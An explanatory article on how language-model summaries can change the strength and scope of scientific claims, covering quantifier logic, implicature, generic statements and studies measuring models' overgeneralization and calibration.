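# Preserving the strength and scope of claims as part of language model honesty

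## What claim strength is and how a restatement can change it

Claim strength is how much a statement commits its speaker to. A doctor who writes "most patients in the trial improved" has committed to less than one who writes "the drug works", and a reader who sees only "the drug works" cannot tell what the trial found. A related property is scope, which is the people, things, times and conditions that a claim covers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarize papers, simplify medical reports and answer questions from documents. They can copy every name and number correctly and still mislead readers by changing how strong or broad a claim is, so preserving strength and scope is part of making these models honest.

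### One sentence about dulaglutide

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their source texts. One source was the abstract of a trial of dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. The investigators concluded that over 26 weeks, at either of two doses (0.75 mg and 1.5 mg), the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. They added that it had no effect on body-mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B restated the finding as the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

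The model kept the drug, the disease, the age group and the outcome. It dropped the doses, the 26 weeks, the background treatment, the lack of effect on body-mass index and the placebo, so a reader no longer knows what the drug was compared with. It also changed the verb from past to present tense. In the trial, 51% of the participants on dulaglutide reached a glycated haemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) below 7.0%, against 14% on placebo. Calling the drug "effective" is defensible given that gap, but a reader can't tell from the word that nearly half of the treated participants did not reach that level.

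The model also added the word "safe", although the investigators' concluding sentence doesn't mention safety. The word presumably came from earlier in the abstract, where they described a safety profile consistent with the one in adults, but that compares two groups without judging whether the drug is safe. *Dulaglutide in Youth with Type 2 Diabetes (T2D)*, their conference abstract, reports vomiting in 15.5% of patients on the drug and 3.9% on placebo, and nausea in 14.6% and 7.8%. None of this makes the model's sentence false, and a paediatrician might well defend it, but anyone who takes it as a summary of the investigators' finding will think they committed themselves to more than they did.

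### Six parts of claim strength

Most of the possible errors in a case like this involve six features of wording. The first is the quantifier, a word or number for how many members of a group the claim covers, such as "some", "most" or "75%". The second is the restriction, which narrows the group itself, as "over 65 with diabetes" does. The other four are tense, certainty, causal wording, and whether the claim describes a result or advises someone to act on it.

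Researchers classify these changes in different ways. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for shifts from quantified to unquantified statements, from past to present tense, and from description to recommendation. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired findings from papers with news reports and tweets about them, and labelled causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied only certainty. The table draws on all three studies, and its quantifier pair comes from *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026). The quantifier and restriction pairs are the researchers' own illustrations; the other four restatements are real model outputs.

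| Part | Before | After | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | "some people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" | "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" | Peters and colleagues |
| Restriction | a finding about seniors with type 2 diabetes | the same finding about all people with diabetes | Wührl and colleagues |
| Tense | coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | coffee "does not significantly increase" them | Peters and Chin-Yee |
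| Certainty | happiness after a birth "may be strongest" the first time | it "is strongest" the first time | Belem and colleagues |
| Causal wording | each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes | each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | Peters and Chin-Yee |
| Advice | findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "government communicators should consider" more formal designs | Peters and Chin-Yee |

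Deleting a quantifier leaves a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantifier. As Peters and colleagues point out, "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can mean some people, many or all of them. A writer may mean "many" while the reader understands "nearly all", and the reader can't tell from the text which the writer meant.

Claims can also be restricted to a time period or an outcome, and a restatement can drop those limits. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents draft systematic reviews and a detector then scans the draft for overclaims. The detector flags, among other patterns, a "long-term survival benefit" based on 12 months of data and conclusions about safety drawn from studies that measured only efficacy. In an example from Wührl and colleagues, a reduced risk of stroke and diabetes becomes "has health benefits".

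Tense matters because a past-tense result refers to the sample that was studied, while the present tense extends it to people in general today. But tense is an imperfect guide, because moving a verb into the past can also make a claim stronger. One paper in the data of Belem and colleagues concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the regimen "significantly reduced" the fat, which turned a forecast into something that had already happened.

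Writers often signal how certain a claim is with a hedge, wording such as "may" or "the study suggests" that lowers its certainty. A hedge can disappear gradually over repeated paraphrases. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases of radiology reports, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The choice of verb also affects how certain a claim sounds. In another of their examples, the paraphrase changes "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

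Causal wording determines whether a claim says that two things occurred together or that one produced the other. The source of the diabetes pair in the table reports that women with more healthy factors had less diabetes. The restatement's "lowers the risk" implies that a woman who takes up one more healthy habit will cut her own risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this pair as a change of tense, but editing the verb changed both the tense and the causal claim.

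Turning a finding into advice goes further than any of the other changes, since a recommendation also depends on costs and alternatives that the study may never have examined. Peters and Chin-Yee note that researchers may have made no recommendation because their evidence was insufficient. Advice also varies in strength. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count changing "should" to "must" as inflation of strength in *Verifiable by Construction*, a test of how well models back clinical claims with quotations.

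The six parts can change independently. Wührl and colleagues describe a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and unhealthy dieting. The public version changed the fathers to "parents" and the adolescents to "kids", and said the conversations "could" cause eating disorders. This made the claim broader and more causal, but less certain. These changes do not cancel out, because adding "could" does not restore the restriction to fathers. LLaMA 3.3 70B made similar changes when restating a trial of two drugs against blood clots after hip and knee replacement. It added "the study suggests" but left out that the investigators had counted clots within 90 days.

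Scope distortion is therefore best defined as any change in claim strength or scope between a source and its restatement. Overgeneralization makes the claim broader or stronger than the source, and undergeneralization makes it narrower or weaker. Logicians use "scope" differently, to describe the order in which a reader interprets a sentence's quantifiers. For example, "every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. Scope distortion concerns which students, books and times a claim covers, and it can happen in a sentence without this ambiguity.

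### Entailment and source faithfulness

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "51% reached the target" entails "some reached the target". A writer can test whether a source entails its restatement by looking for a situation in which the source is true and the restatement is false. For example, if dulaglutide's benefit disappeared after a year, the investigators' sentence about 26 weeks would still be true, but the sentence that the drug "is effective" would be doubtful.

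An entailment test checks only whether a restatement follows from its source, so it misses restatements that weaken the claim. "Some participants on dulaglutide reached the target" follows from the 51% figure but is far weaker than what the investigators reported. Source faithfulness is a stricter standard that requires a restatement to agree with its source, whether or not the source is true.

The last clause of that definition goes back to a distinction that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied to machine-written news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, and asked separately whether it was true. For example, one summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, but the article gave no year, so the detail was true but unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues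 were willing to accept true additions of this kind, while acknowledging that researchers disagreed about it. Their position is easier to agree with for an added date than for a dropped restriction, because the date leaves the article's own claim unchanged, whereas dropping a restriction attributes a different claim to the article. They also found that automatic estimates of whether the article entailed the summary tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than measures of word overlap or similarity did.

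A claim can also be faithful to its source and still be false. Zhang and colleagues observe that a quotation from a clinical guideline can fully support a model's claim, yet the claim can be wrong because the guideline is out of date. A true claim can be stronger than its source supports. The detector in *meta-pipe* flags "Smoking caused increased mortality" if the data come from a cohort study, in which researchers follow people without assigning them to smoke or not. Smoking does increase mortality, but a single cohort study may show only that smokers died sooner, and a summary of that study should not claim more than that.

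Belem and colleagues also distinguish expressed certainty from calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model relaying a radiologist's finding could still change "possibly" to "is", which would misrepresent the radiologist's confidence rather than the model's own.

### Language models, preference training and LLM judges

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to come next in a given context. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. Maynez and colleagues noted that training a summarizer to imitate human-written summaries does not necessarily reward faithfulness, because a sentence can be a very likely summary and still claim more than the document does.

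After this first stage, developers usually adjust a model with preference training. People compare or rate answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict the ratings and then scores the language model's answers during training. The language model therefore learns whatever the raters reward, including habits that nobody meant to teach. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters favour confident, widely applicable answers and mark down hedged or complicated ones, but they did not test this. Belem and colleagues consider the same explanation among others and say that existing studies do not establish it for rewriting.

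An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Researchers use them because people cannot read tens of thousands of sentence pairs at reasonable cost. Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each source with its rewrite, labelled "Text A" and "Text B", and rate on a five-point scale which one stated the main finding with greater certainty. They ran every pair in both orders because such models can favour whichever text comes first or last. If the two ratings pointed in opposite directions, they counted a tie.

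They then compared the judge with 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly with one another, but the judge's ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.47 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking), compared with 0.34 for a typical person. This is a good reason to trust the judge's averages over many pairs, but a weaker reason to trust its rating of any particular pair.

A judge's rubric affects which errors it catches. Zhang and colleagues had their judge assess how much of a clinical claim the attached quotations support, rather than which of two texts sounds more certain. A judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. A judge that followed this rule would reject "safe and effective" but accept "some participants reached the target".

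These definitions leave three questions open. The first is when scope distortion is dishonest, rather than careless or a simplification the reader asked for. The second is how to measure it across thousands of texts if people disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. The third is how developers can penalize it without teaching models to hedge everything, since the surest way to avoid overstating a finding is to commit to almost nothing.

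## How some, most and all order claims by strength

The entailment test needs an account of when a sentence is true. For "some", "most" and "all", linguists take theirs from generalized quantifier theory, which treats a quantifier as a relation between two sets. Logicians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper applied it to English in a 1981 paper. In "most diabetic patients improved", the restriction picks out the set of diabetic patients, and the verb picks out the set of everyone who improved. If A is the set of diabetic patients and B the set of people who improved, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives these truth conditions:

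- "All A are B" is true if no member of A is outside B (A ⊆ B).
- "Most A are B" is true if more members of A are inside B than outside it (|A ∩ B| > |A − B|).
- "Some A are B" is true if at least one member of A is in B (A ∩ B ≠ ∅).

In a group of 20 diabetic patients, "all improved" is true only if 20 patients improved, "most improved" only if at least 11 did, and "some improved" only if at least one did. "All" entails "most", and "most" entails "some", but neither entailment holds in reverse. If all 20 patients improved, it is still true that some of them did.

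"All" entails "most" and "some" unless the group is empty. Aristotle assumed that "all A are B" is true only if A has members, but modern logicians don't. If a trial enrolled nobody over 90, modern logicians count "all patients over 90 improved" as true, because no patient over 90 failed to improve, while "most patients over 90 improved" and "some patients over 90 improved" are both false. Aristotle's assumption is the better guide for writing summaries, since a reader told that all the patients over 90 improved will assume there were some.

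"Many" is harder to place, because its threshold depends on context. Zimmermann (2007), in *Barwise & Cooper (1981). Generalized Quantifiers and Natural Language*, imagines that 20 Swedes have won the Nobel Prize and that 20 Swedes live in Berlin. "Many Swedes have won the Nobel Prize" then seems true and "many Swedes live in Berlin" seems false, although the number is the same. A checker can verify "most" by counting, but for "many" it also needs an estimate of the number a reader would expect.

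Zimmermann also shows why "most" needs a restriction, meaning the group it counts within. Suppose a room holds five adults, all awake, and five children, four of them asleep. "Most children are asleep" is true, but "most people here are sleeping children" is false, since only four of the ten are. "For most people here, if the person is a child, the person is asleep" has a different meaning too, because it would be true even if only one child were asleep. Logic counts the "if" statement as true of every adult, so it would hold for six of the ten people even though most of the children were awake. "Most children are asleep" is about the proportion of children who are asleep, so the restriction is needed to set the denominator.

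### What happens when a restatement drops the restriction

Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients, 20 of whom have diabetes. Fifteen of the diabetic patients improve, and so do 10 of the other 80. "Most diabetic patients improved" is true, because 15 of the 20 did. If a summarizer deletes "diabetic", the sentence becomes false, because only 25 of the 100 patients improved.

Adding the restriction back can also make a true sentence false, so with "most" it isn't valid to infer a new claim by either adding or dropping a restriction. If 5 of the 20 diabetic patients and 60 of the other 80 had improved, "most patients improved" would be true (65 out of 100), but "most diabetic patients improved" would be false.

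In a claim about "all" patients, adding a restriction such as "diabetic" is safe, but removing it can make a true claim false. In a trial of 100 patients, 20 of them diabetic, if everyone improves, then all the diabetic patients improve. But if all 20 diabetic patients improve and only 10 of the others do, "all diabetic patients improved" is true and "all patients improved" is false. With "some", removing the restriction is safe, because a diabetic patient who improved is a patient who improved. Adding it is not, because the only patients who improved might be ones without diabetes.

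| Quantifier | Deleting "diabetic" from a true claim | Adding "diabetic" to a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | can make it false | keeps it true |
| Most patients | can make it false | can make it false |
| Some patients | keeps it true | can make it false |
| No patients | can make it false | keeps it true |

Linguists call this property monotonicity. "At least five" behaves like "some", while "at least two-thirds of the" behaves like "most". So a claim about a minimum count stays true when a restriction is dropped, but a claim about a proportion may not. "At least 15 diabetic patients improved" entails "at least 15 patients improved". But changing "75% of diabetic patients improved" to "75% of patients improved" overstates the clinic's true rate of 25% by a factor of three.

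In practice, a summarizer rarely knows what happened to the other 80 people, because a trial of diabetic patients does not enrol them. "Most diabetic patients improved" is a claim about diabetic patients only. For "most patients improved" to be true as well, at least 36 of the other 80 would have to improve, and the trial gives no evidence about whether they would.

A more general noun can make a claim weaker or stronger, depending on the quantifier. "I saw a dog" is a weaker claim than "I saw a spaniel", but "all dogs bark" is a stronger claim than "all spaniels bark". In *Some reflections on scalar strength*, Horn (2021) calls scales that run from "animal" to "spaniel" "vertical" and separates them from "horizontal" scales such as "some, many, most, all". An editor who removes a qualifying word therefore has to check the quantifier before deciding whether the claim has become stronger or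 weaker.

A writer can also drop detail from the rest of a sentence that uses "every", "most" or "some", and the new claim will follow from the original. In Zimmermann's example, "every letter arrived yesterday morning" entails "every letter arrived yesterday". Quantifiers that set an upper limit, such as "less than two", reverse the direction of entailment. "Fewer than 5% of patients had severe nausea" does not entail "fewer than 5% of patients had nausea", so deleting "severe" makes the treatment sound safer than the trial showed.

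### Why "some" suggests "not all"

Readers usually take more from a sentence than it entails. If 15 of 20 diabetic patients improved, the report "some diabetic patients improved" is true, but a reader would be surprised to learn that three-quarters of them did.

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. Among other things, they expect a speaker to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires and not to say things without adequate evidence. Grice introduced the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it.

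When someone says "some athletes smoke", a listener can infer that not all athletes smoke. "All athletes smoke" would have been just as easy to say and more informative, so a cooperative speaker who knew it to be true would have said it. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature because the listener compares the speaker's word with stronger words on the same scale.

A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not an entailment, without contradiction. For example, a speaker can say "some athletes smoke" and add "indeed, all do", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out. Context can also change the implicature. If Fred asks Gina whether she knows that all athletes smoke and she answers "some athletes smoke", she conveys that she doesn't know about the rest.

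In the clinic, the inference to "not all" happens to be correct, because five diabetic patients did not improve, but the inference to "not most" is misleading. "Most" is also on Horn's scale, so a reader can reason that a writer who knew most of the patients had improved would have written "most". The reader will conclude either that most did not improve or that the writer does not know, and both conclusions are wrong.

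This step needs caution because Grice's reasoning predicts too many inferences. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the same argument would make "some athletes smoke" convey "not several" or "not 13%", which speakers rarely mean. So listeners don't rule out an alternative just because it is more informative. The inference from "some" to "not all" is the standard example, but looking at how people use the words is a better way to settle whether readers also infer "not most".

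Weakening a claim can also make a treatment look better than it is. If none of the 20 diabetic patients improved, "Not all diabetic patients improved" is true, but most readers will take it to mean that some did. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly breaks one of these expectations is "liable to mislead". Whether that makes the speaker dishonest depends on how one defines honesty.

### How people match these words to percentages

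Evidence about "not most" comes from QuRe, a dataset that Li, Menon and colleagues (2023) built for *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*. They collected 744 Wikipedia sentences containing percentages and asked crowd workers to replace a percentage in each with one of 15 words. In a sentence about a Pittsburgh neighbourhood, for example, "4% Hispanic" became "few Hispanic". Three people annotated each sentence, and their agreement on the word was only fair, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

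Even so, the averages were far apart. Annotators used "most" for shares averaging 69%, "some" for about 22% and "few" for about 7%. Another 25 people gave the percentages they associated with each word, and their range for "some" was also closer to "few" than to "most". So someone who reads that "some" diabetic patients improved will probably picture a minority. The average for "all" was about 88%, which suggests that people use even this word more loosely than its definition in set theory.

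Li and colleagues then tested whether language models could recover the percentages. They used models trained to score how strongly one sentence entails another. Their baseline, the "literal listener", scored how strongly "some apples are red" entails "30% of apples are red", and did the same for other percentages. This is an odd question to ask, since "some" does not entail any particular percentage. The "pragmatic listener" turned it round and asked how well "some" would describe a world in which 30% of apples are red. With p for the percentage and q for the quantifier, the formula is

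L₁(p | q) ∝ S₀(q | p) · P(p)

where S₀ is the score for using the word q to describe p, and P(p) is how probable that percentage was to begin with.

For "some kites are made of plastic", the literal listener predicted 80–100% and the pragmatic listener predicted 10–50%, and 62% of human judges preferred the pragmatic range. But for "most owls live in forests", 66% preferred the literal listener's 80–100% to the pragmatic listener's 60–100%. Across QuRe, the overlap between the predicted and correct ranges was 26.3 out of 100 for the pragmatic listener and 21.7 for the literal listener. The pragmatic listener's single best guess fell within the correct range 25% of the time, compared with 24% for the literal listener and 8% for random guessing. The models were small by today's standards, with a few hundred million parameters, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

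*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models with 240 people in six languages. Each image contained 100 black squares and white circles in varying proportions. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, and also estimated the proportion of squares. People used "most" most often when they judged the proportion to be 91–100%. The two models that reason before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, used it most often between 51% and 70%.

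These two models estimated the proportions fairly accurately, so miscounting does not explain the gap. They used "most" for anything from just over half upward, which is close to what its truth condition allows. The human peak may be somewhat inflated because "most" was the strongest option, with "all" and "nearly all" left out. In QuRe, where "all" and "generally" were available, the average for "most" was much lower. But if readers do tend to picture a large majority, a model that writes "most" for 55% can overstate a result even though its sentence is true.

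### How models choose words for probabilities

Recent tests of larger models have mostly used likelihood words such as "likely" and "unlikely", which order probabilities the way quantifiers order proportions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares models' readings of these words with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. Most models could convert the words to numbers and back coherently, but a few did no better than chance.

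A summarizer usually has to turn numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this step. In their hypothetical scenario, another program had forecast an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, by producing 100 probability estimates. They simulated these estimates with 100 distributions, with peaks from 5% to 95% and varying amounts of spread. Each model had to choose one of seven likelihood words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was. The researchers used six settings and ten levels of output randomness, and repeated each prompt ten times.

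Their calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher numbers. It runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes a model for leaving some of the words unused.

| Model | Likelihood words | Certainty words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 also gave the same answer every time it saw the same input. No model scored above 0.40 on certainty. The models kept using phrases such as "somewhat certain" no matter how widely the estimates were spread. Giving them the distribution's peak and concentration directly did not improve their scores, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

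A model could get the order right and still mislead, for instance by calling a 20% chance "likely" and a 40% chance "very likely". The researchers therefore also compared the likelihood words with ranges published by experts, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine models leaned towards overstating the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 by only one point.

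The low certainty scores are partly due to how the researchers measured spread. When they used the variance of the distribution instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Most of the models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters, so GPT-5.4 is the best guide to what leading models can do. Its likelihood results suggest that a strong model can match words to numbers well when it has to pick from a fixed list. A model writing a summary has no such list and may not take the number into account.

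### How reasoning changes a model's reading of "some"

To choose the right word, a model must also anticipate what readers will infer from it. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer "not all" from "some", and whether longer reasoning changes the answer. They told a model that a speaker had said "some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believed "not all boys play". They used the same model throughout and varied only how much it could reason before answering.

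More reasoning generally made models more literal. In 30 of 40 open models, it reduced the usual inference from "some" to "not all", the one from "or" to "not both", or both. The share of answers that accepted "not all" fell by 51 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, and by 21 points in GPT-5 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Four of the open models became less literal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, became 9 points more likely to infer "not all".

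Qwen3-8B seemed to reach the everyday reading of "some" as "some but not all" early in its reasoning, then abandon it when it checked what "some" strictly entails. When Kou and colleagues stopped the model after 128 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), it accepted "not all" 37 points more often than with no reasoning. After 1,024 tokens, it accepted "not all" 22 points less often than with no reasoning. In two models with eight billion parameters, taking the answer after the first 128 tokens improved accuracy on these items without making literal answers worse.

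When it reasoned, however, Qwen3-8B became more accurate on figurative language and slightly more inclined to infer "not excellent" from "good". Even for people, some pairs of words prompt an implicature more strongly than others. Tests that use only "some" and "all" may therefore overestimate what models understand, according to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

Kou and colleagues tested how models read sentences, not how they write or grade them. But if longer reasoning also makes an LLM judge read "some" more literally, it could be more likely to miss a change from "most" to "some".

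## Why generic and present-tense statements sound broader than findings

The sentence "diabetic patients improve" is a generic. It has no quantifier, so the truth conditions for "some", "most" and "all" don't apply to it. To judge how far such a sentence overstates a finding, a checker has to know what readers take it to mean. Linguists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s and still disagree.

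### Why no fixed percentage makes a generic true

"Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although male ducks and ducklings don't lay any, while "Ducks are female" sounds false. But every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. Any minimum percentage that made the first sentence true would therefore also make the second one true.

In more extreme examples, people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although less than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, according to *Do ducks lay eggs*. They reject "Canadians are right-handed", although about 80% of Canadians are, according to *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026).

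Generics also can't answer a question about quantity. If someone asks how many tigers are striped, you can answer "most tigers are striped" or "some tigers are striped", but not "tigers are striped".

Generic statements about medicine often leave out even more. Adding "most" or "all" to "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" would only specify how many statins have this effect. A patient wants to know how many people benefit, and the sentence doesn't mention people.

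### What the main theories propose

Hermans and colleagues describe two readings of generics proposed by the linguist Ariel Cohen, both based on probabilities. On the absolute reading, which Cohen treats as the default, a generic is true if more than half of the category has the property. On the relative reading, it is true if the property is more common in that category than in others. Cohen counts only members that have the property or one of its alternatives. For "Ducks lay eggs", the alternatives are other ways of producing young, so drakes aren't counted. The mosquito generic is true on the relative reading because other insects carry the virus even less often. "Canadians are right-handed" is false on the relative reading but true on the absolute one, so the theory also has to explain why listeners don't use the default there.

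Another tradition takes a generic to mean that all normal members of the category have the property. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) points out that "birds lay eggs" is difficult for this view, because male birds are normal but don't lay eggs. The philosopher Bernhard Nickel answers that a category can have several ways of being normal. On his account, a generic is true if all the members that are normal in one relevant way have the property, and being a fertile female is one way for a bird to be normal with respect to reproduction. The same reasoning lets "elephants live in Africa" and "elephants live in Asia" both be true. It also makes generics hard to refute, since a defender of "the drug works" can call every patient who did not respond abnormal in the relevant way.

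Sarah-Jane Leslie, also a philosopher, thinks the search for a hidden quantifier is a mistake. In her view, generics express a default way of generalizing that does not depend on counting. People generalize from what strikes them as characteristic, distinctive or dangerous, and they need quantifiers only when they want to report how many. Leslie does describe the circumstances in which generics are true, though she does not present them as rules that speakers follow:

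- The exceptions must merely lack the property, and not have a rival property instead.
- If the property belongs to a characteristic dimension of the category, such as how an animal reproduces, it is enough that some members have it.
- If the property is striking, some members must have it and the rest must be disposed to have it.
- In all other cases, almost all members must have it.

"Ducks lay eggs" is true even though drakes don't lay them, because drakes have no rival way of producing young. "Canadians are right-handed" is false because some Canadians have the rival property of being left-handed. If Leslie is right, the same wording requires different amounts of evidence for benefits and for harms. "The drug causes liver failure" could sound true after a handful of cases, while "the drug clears up acne" would need to hold for nearly everyone who takes it.

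The philosopher Rachel Sterken argues that what a generic means depends on its context. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, compare the hidden element in her theory to the word "that", which can refer to different things in different contexts. They give the example of a Reddit comment that says "Swimmers have long torsos" straight after a remark about runners' legs. In that conversation, the sentence compares elite athletes and isn't about recreational swimmers. If Sterken is right, a summarizer can change a claim even while copying it word for word, because a generic in a specialist journal may express a narrower generalization than the same sentence in a chatbot's answer to a patient.

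### How a reader gets a percentage from a generic

The cognitive scientists Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman keep the idea of a threshold but assume that the listener doesn't know where it is. In their model, "the drug relieves migraine" means that the share of patients it helps is above some threshold, and the listener considers every threshold from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the drug helps a share p of patients, the probability that the threshold lies below p is simply p. So after hearing the generic, the listener's belief in p is

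P(p | generic) ∝ p · P(p)

where P(p) is how probable the listener thought p was beforehand.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new migraine drug helps nobody, a 30% chance that it helps a fifth of patients and a 20% chance that it helps nine-tenths of them. The reader multiplies each share of patients by its prior probability, then divides each result by their total, 0.24, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

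| Share of patients helped | Belief before | Share × belief | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

Before reading the sentence, this person expected the drug to help 24% of patients on average. Afterwards, they expected it to help 72.5%, although the sentence contained no number.

A specialist could read the same sentence differently. Suppose she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug does nothing, but knows that successful migraine drugs usually help about 40% of patients. She assigns a probability of 0.45 to the drug helping 40% of patients and 0.05 to it helping 90%. The same calculation gives her an average of 50%. Neither reader has made a mistake. They got different percentages because the generic doesn't specify one, so each relied on background beliefs.

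The total in the calculation, 0.24, is also the average share the first reader expected beforehand. So the generic multiplies the reader's belief in each share by that share divided by 0.24, which raises belief in shares above 24% and lowers it for shares below that. A speaker in this model compares using the generic with staying silent. If the speaker knows the drug helps 90% of patients, the generic raises the reader's belief in the true figure from 0.2 to 0.75. If the drug helps only 20%, the generic lowers that belief from 0.3 to 0.25, so the speaker would do better to say nothing.

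This explains the puzzling examples fairly well. Hardly any kind of animal carries the West Nile virus, so 1% of mosquitoes is far more than a listener expects. The share of right-handed people is much the same in every country, so a listener learns nothing new from "Canadians are right-handed." *Generics and Alternatives* (2020) makes a similar proposal but scores a generic by subtracting how common the property is in the alternatives from how common it is in the category. The result is slightly more than zero for mosquitoes and about zero for Canadians.

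### Why a true generic can still mislead

In the migraine example, the generic becomes worth saying at any share above 24%, but the reader ends up expecting 72.5%. The psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman found a similar gap in four experiments published in 2010. They invented animals so that nobody would have prior beliefs about them. When people were told what share of "lorches" had purple feathers, they often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true even if the share was below half. When people saw only the generic, they estimated the share at over 90%. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) notes that there was no such gap for "most lorches have purple feathers".

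Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) give a more worrying example. Someone who hears "parrots carry psittacosis", a disease that people can catch from birds, will reasonably conclude that most or all parrots have it. The speaker could have said it because a few birds were infected. A writer who checks only whether a sentence is true will therefore let through generics that mislead readers.

Hermans and colleagues found that people judge generics more strictly when they can see the numbers. They advertised their experiment as a study of how people summarize scientific information truthfully but briefly. The 175 students in the final sample saw how many members of two alien groups had some feature, then rated from −3 to 3 whether a generic about one group was a justifiable conclusion. The average rating was 1.40 when about three-quarters of the group had the feature, −0.16 when about half did,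 and −1.31 when about a quarter did.

The share of the group with the feature explained 66% of the variation in the ratings, while the difference between the two groups' shares explained less than 1%. This is only weak evidence against theories based on comparison, because the two groups never differed by more than about 20 percentage points, which gave comparison little chance to matter. The result may also fit Tessler and Goodman's model better than it seems to. People who know nothing about aliens might consider every share equally likely and so expect an average of 50%, and the ratings changed from negative to positive just above 50%.

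Students were only slightly more willing to accept generics about dangerous features, and only when about half the group had them. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports an effect of danger in three experiments, but a smaller one than earlier work had suggested. It also reports that people endorse some of the textbook examples less than theorists assume.

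Cimpian's participants accepted generics even when a low percentage of the group had the property, while participants in the experiment by Hermans and colleagues mostly did not. One likely reason is that the first group judged whether a sentence was true, and the second judged whether it was a justifiable conclusion from data. Another likely reason is that each student in the second experiment saw high, middling and low percentages, which made the low ones look worse. For a summarizer, "justifiable conclusion" is the better test, and by that test a result that holds for a quarter of patients does not support a generic.

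### Whether the past tense helps

Scientists often use generics. Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles for a 2019 paper and found at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of them. One of their examples is "group discussion improves lie detection". Common advice is to write "improved" instead, so that the sentence reports only what happened in the study.

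The evidence that generic and present-tense wording changes what readers think is mixed. In DeJesus's experiments, readers generally rated generic summaries as more important than non-generic ones, but rated them as more conclusive and more generalizable only under some conditions. In four of the experiments, changing only the tense did not affect readers' judgments of importance, but a difference appeared when readers saw both versions together and had to choose the more important one. Readers noticed limits more reliably when a title had two signals, such as a past-tense verb and "under certain circumstances".

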